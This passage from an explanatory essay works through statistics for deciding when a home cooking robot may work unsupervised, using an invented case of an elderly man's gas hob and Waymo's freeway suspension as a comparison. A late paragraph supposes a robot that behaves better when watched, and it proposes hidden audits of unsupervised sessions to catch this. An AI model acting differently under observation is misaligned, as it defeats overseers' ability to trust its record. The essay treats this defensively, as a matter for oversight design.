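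Having someone on call is useful only if they can act in time. In HomeLoop, the simulated house with a smoke alarm, a neglected pan ignited after 170 seconds. A remote operator who needs five minutes to answer an alert and put on a headset can't prevent that fire.

After supervision ends, somebody has to keep counting incidents, and one source isn't enough. Douglas's checks against medical records couldn't reveal incidents that carers had missed, but comparing two complete lists gives an estimate of them. Suppose that in one month, residents across many homes report 12 burners left on, the stoves' own electronic logs show 15, and nine incidents appear on both lists. The residents noticed nine of the 15 in the logs, or 60%. If they noticed 60% of all incidents, the true total is

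12 / 0.6 = 20

The two lists contain 18 different incidents, so about two are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to miss the same incidents, such as a burner left on its lowest setting.

A stove log also records less about the family than a camera does. Road to VR reports that Børnich describes privacy at home as a trade in which owners get a more useful robot if they share more data. But for incident reporting, at least, it may be enough to know when a burner went on and off.

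Permission to work unsupervised would lapse when the software changes, the family buys a new stove, or someone moves in. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every update, so an update may add behaviour that nobody has tested.

### How many uneventful sessions are enough?

The calculation for Mrs Bell's trial period at home has a shortcut. If p is the chance of harm in each of n independent sessions, the highest rate that still reasonably fits an uneventful record, called the 95% upper bound, is the value of p at which

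(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, after 30 sessions without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 10%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 sessions without harm, which is more than eight years of cooking once a day in one home. Even if none of Memo's 121 laundry sessions had caused harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 40.

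A family that runs one session a day would need about eight years to record 3,000 sessions, and the software would change many times before they finished. But 1,000 homes that use the same robot and software can record that many in three days. Pooling their data is the only realistic way to measure rare harm from real use.

The difficulty is that sessions in one home aren't independent. They share the same stove and the same light, and often the same few recipes. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, which estimates how much information the repetition costs:

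design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of sessions per home, and ρ is how similar outcomes are within a home, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose 100 homes record 30 sessions each and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.9, so the 3,000 sessions provide about as much information as 770 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 4 in 1,000. The formula is only a rough guide when harm is very rare, but it shows why the number of sessions alone can mislead.

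Testing in more homes therefore helps more than running more sessions in the same homes. Suppose a robot reliably fails with a certain kind of stove control, and 1% of homes have it. A trial in 100 homes has a 37% chance of including no home with that control, however many meals the robot cooks. The rule of three applies to homes as well, so a trial would need about 300 homes for a 95% chance of including at least one with the control. By the same reasoning, a feature found in as many as one home in seven could have been absent from all 20 of Memo's homes.

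Simulation is better for finding situations to test in real kitchens than for replacing these counts. A maker could simulate a million suppers, pick the 50 situations in which the robot came closest to trouble, and stage those under supervision. If the robot does much worse in the real kitchens than in the simulator, the maker shouldn't rely on the simulated rate.

### A worked example: supper on one stove

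The robot, people and numbers in this example are invented. Mr Doyle is 81 and lives alone. His mind is clear, but his arthritis makes it hard to lift a pan. He wants a robot to cook his supper on a gas hob. Unlike NEO, this robot can handle hot things. He, his daughter and the maker agree on a limit of one dangerous lapse per 1,000 suppers. They assume that one lapse in 20 would cause a fire or an injury if nobody was watching. The limit therefore allows one such accident per 20,000 suppers, or about one every 55 years if the robot cooks every night.

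The robot first answers questions about 200 pictures of Mr Doyle's kitchen. It recognises the hazard in 97 of the 100 hazardous pictures and wrongly flags eight of the 100 safe ones. The three hazards it misses all involve cleaning products near food, so Mr Doyle's daughter moves the products to a locked cupboard. The robot then cooks 60 suppers with a supervisor in the kitchen.

| Suppers | Finished without help | Finished with help | Not finished | Dangerous lapses |
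|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 21 to 40 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 to 60 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In its one lapse, the robot served the soup but left the gas burning. It seems to have improved a great deal since, and Mr Doyle would like the supervisor to stop coming. But one lapse in 60 suppers is compatible with a true lapse rate from about 0.09% to 8%. That range includes the 0.1% limit, so the result falls in the middle band and supervision continues.

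Picking out a good stretch afterwards makes any record look better, so counting only the last 40 suppers, which had no lapses, would be misleading. Even 40 suppers without a lapse are compatible with a lapse rate of about 7%.

The maker also has records of 40,000 supervised suppers in other homes with the same software.

| Type of hob | Homes | Suppers | Dangerous lapses | Lapses per 1,000 suppers |
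|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 30 | 1,500 | 9 | 6 |
| Induction | 770 | 38,500 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Both | 800 | 40,000 | 12 | 0.3 |

Mr Doyle cooks with gas, and the lapse rate for gas is six times the limit, even though the overall rate, which a salesperson could honestly quote, is well below it. His own record also fits the gas rate better, because the chance of at least one lapse in 60 suppers is about 30% at that rate and under 2% at the overall rate.

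The gas hob is therefore in the worst band, and more suppers without incident would be a poor reason to relax supervision. Mr Doyle can keep the supervisor, go back to delivered meals, or replace the hob. He chooses an induction hob that switches itself off after 30 minutes. The upper bound for induction hobs is about 0.2 lapses per 1,000 suppers. It would stay below the limit even if repeated sessions in the same homes reduced the effective sample size to a quarter.

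The supervisor still watches the first 30 suppers on the new hob. That is too few to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it can reveal a serious problem in this particular kitchen. If glare from the window made the robot misread the controls at one supper in ten, the supervisor would have a 96% chance of seeing it happen at least once in 30 suppers.

Nothing goes wrong, so the supervisor moves from watching to being on call. The permission covers soup, porridge and ready-cooked meals while Mr Doyle is at home and awake. It excludes frying, because hot oil can catch fire well before the 30-minute cut-off. The maker compares the hob's log with Mr Doyle's own reports each month.

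In March, the maker sends out a software update and runs the same 5,000 simulated suppers with both versions. The old version has four dangerous lapses and the new one has 15. If the two were equally safe, the new version would do that much worse by luck only about 1% of the time. Mr Doyle can stay on the old version or have the supervisor back. The robot can go on folding his laundry alone if it has passed a separate check for that task.

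### What driverless cars add

Driverless cars already work under this kind of divided permission, and they have outcome data that home robots lack. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* described the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. The analysis found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

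On November 11, California nevertheless barred those cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, but a week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

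A system with a good average safety record can still have a serious fault in particular situations. An injury rate across hundreds of millions of miles is little guide to safety in rare situations such as a freeway closure, just as the maker's overall rate did not show the trouble with gas hobs. California withdrew permission after near misses, without waiting for an injury, and only for the type of road where they happened. A household procedure could likewise restrict an agent's use of the stove after it leaves a burner on, even if nothing burned.

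The comparison with self-driving cars also suggests that home robots won't have such evidence soon. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is about as low. Waymo took years to drive that far. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that companies are only starting to test humanoids for home use and that experts expect wider adoption to take years.

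Crashes are also easier to count than dangerous lapses in the kitchen. They often leave a police report or an insurance claim, and human drivers provide a baseline. Someone who scorches a worktop may replace it without reporting the accident. Unless we know how often people have dangerous lapses when cooking at home, it is hard to say whether a limit of 1 in 1,000 is strict or lax.

### Cost, false reassurance and bored supervisors

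Cost is the most obvious objection. At Tau's price of $30 an hour, 3,000 supervised suppers of 45 minutes each would cost $67,500, more than three times the price of a NEO. This is only a rough estimate, because the hourly price covers the robot as well as its operator, but no family would pay close to that much. Shared among 1,000 homes, the cost would be under $70 each. Many makers already pay remote operators to help their robots, so much of the extra work would be recording what the operators do and why.

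Small companies would still find this harder than large ones, so they might call every intervention "training". A shared definition of an intervention, which an outside body could audit, would make that harder to do. For jobs where mistakes do little harm, such as folding towels, a family could reasonably skip most of the procedure.

A more serious worry is that a certificate would make people feel safer than they should, as the CPT's specificity of 91% can. A robot's certificate should therefore state how often robots with the same permission later caused harm, how many homes that figure comes from, and which tasks nobody tested. People may still ignore these details, which is another reason to rely on a wall switch or an automatic cut-off where one exists.

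The certificate could also be wrong because the robot behaves better when somebody is watching. Supervisors would have some protection against this if they reviewed a random sample of unsupervised sessions without telling the robot which ones. If the logs show that it leaves burners on more often when unsupervised, its supervised record made it look safer than it is, and the permission should end.

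The supervisors may be the weakest part of the procedure. Someone who has watched a robot cook 500 good suppers will probably not watch the 501st closely. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Inattention also makes the evidence less reliable, because unnoticed lapses are recorded as good sessions. If supervisors notice only half of the lapses, supporting the same conclusion takes 6,000 apparently uneventful sessions instead of 3,000.

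Makers can measure how often remote supervisors catch lapses by occasionally inserting a recording of a past lapse into the video feed and seeing whether the supervisor presses stop. If supervisors catch 16 out of 20, the maker should count each uneventful session as about 0.8 of a session. Supervisors would probably catch more if they worked shorter shifts and watched only the riskiest minutes, such as when the robot lights a burner or finishes cooking. Remote supervisors also get less information than a person in the room. They can't smell gas, and according to Road to VR, current headsets give operators little sense of touch and probably some delay. Having someone in the kitchen would be safer for the first suppers the robot cooks on an unfamiliar stove.
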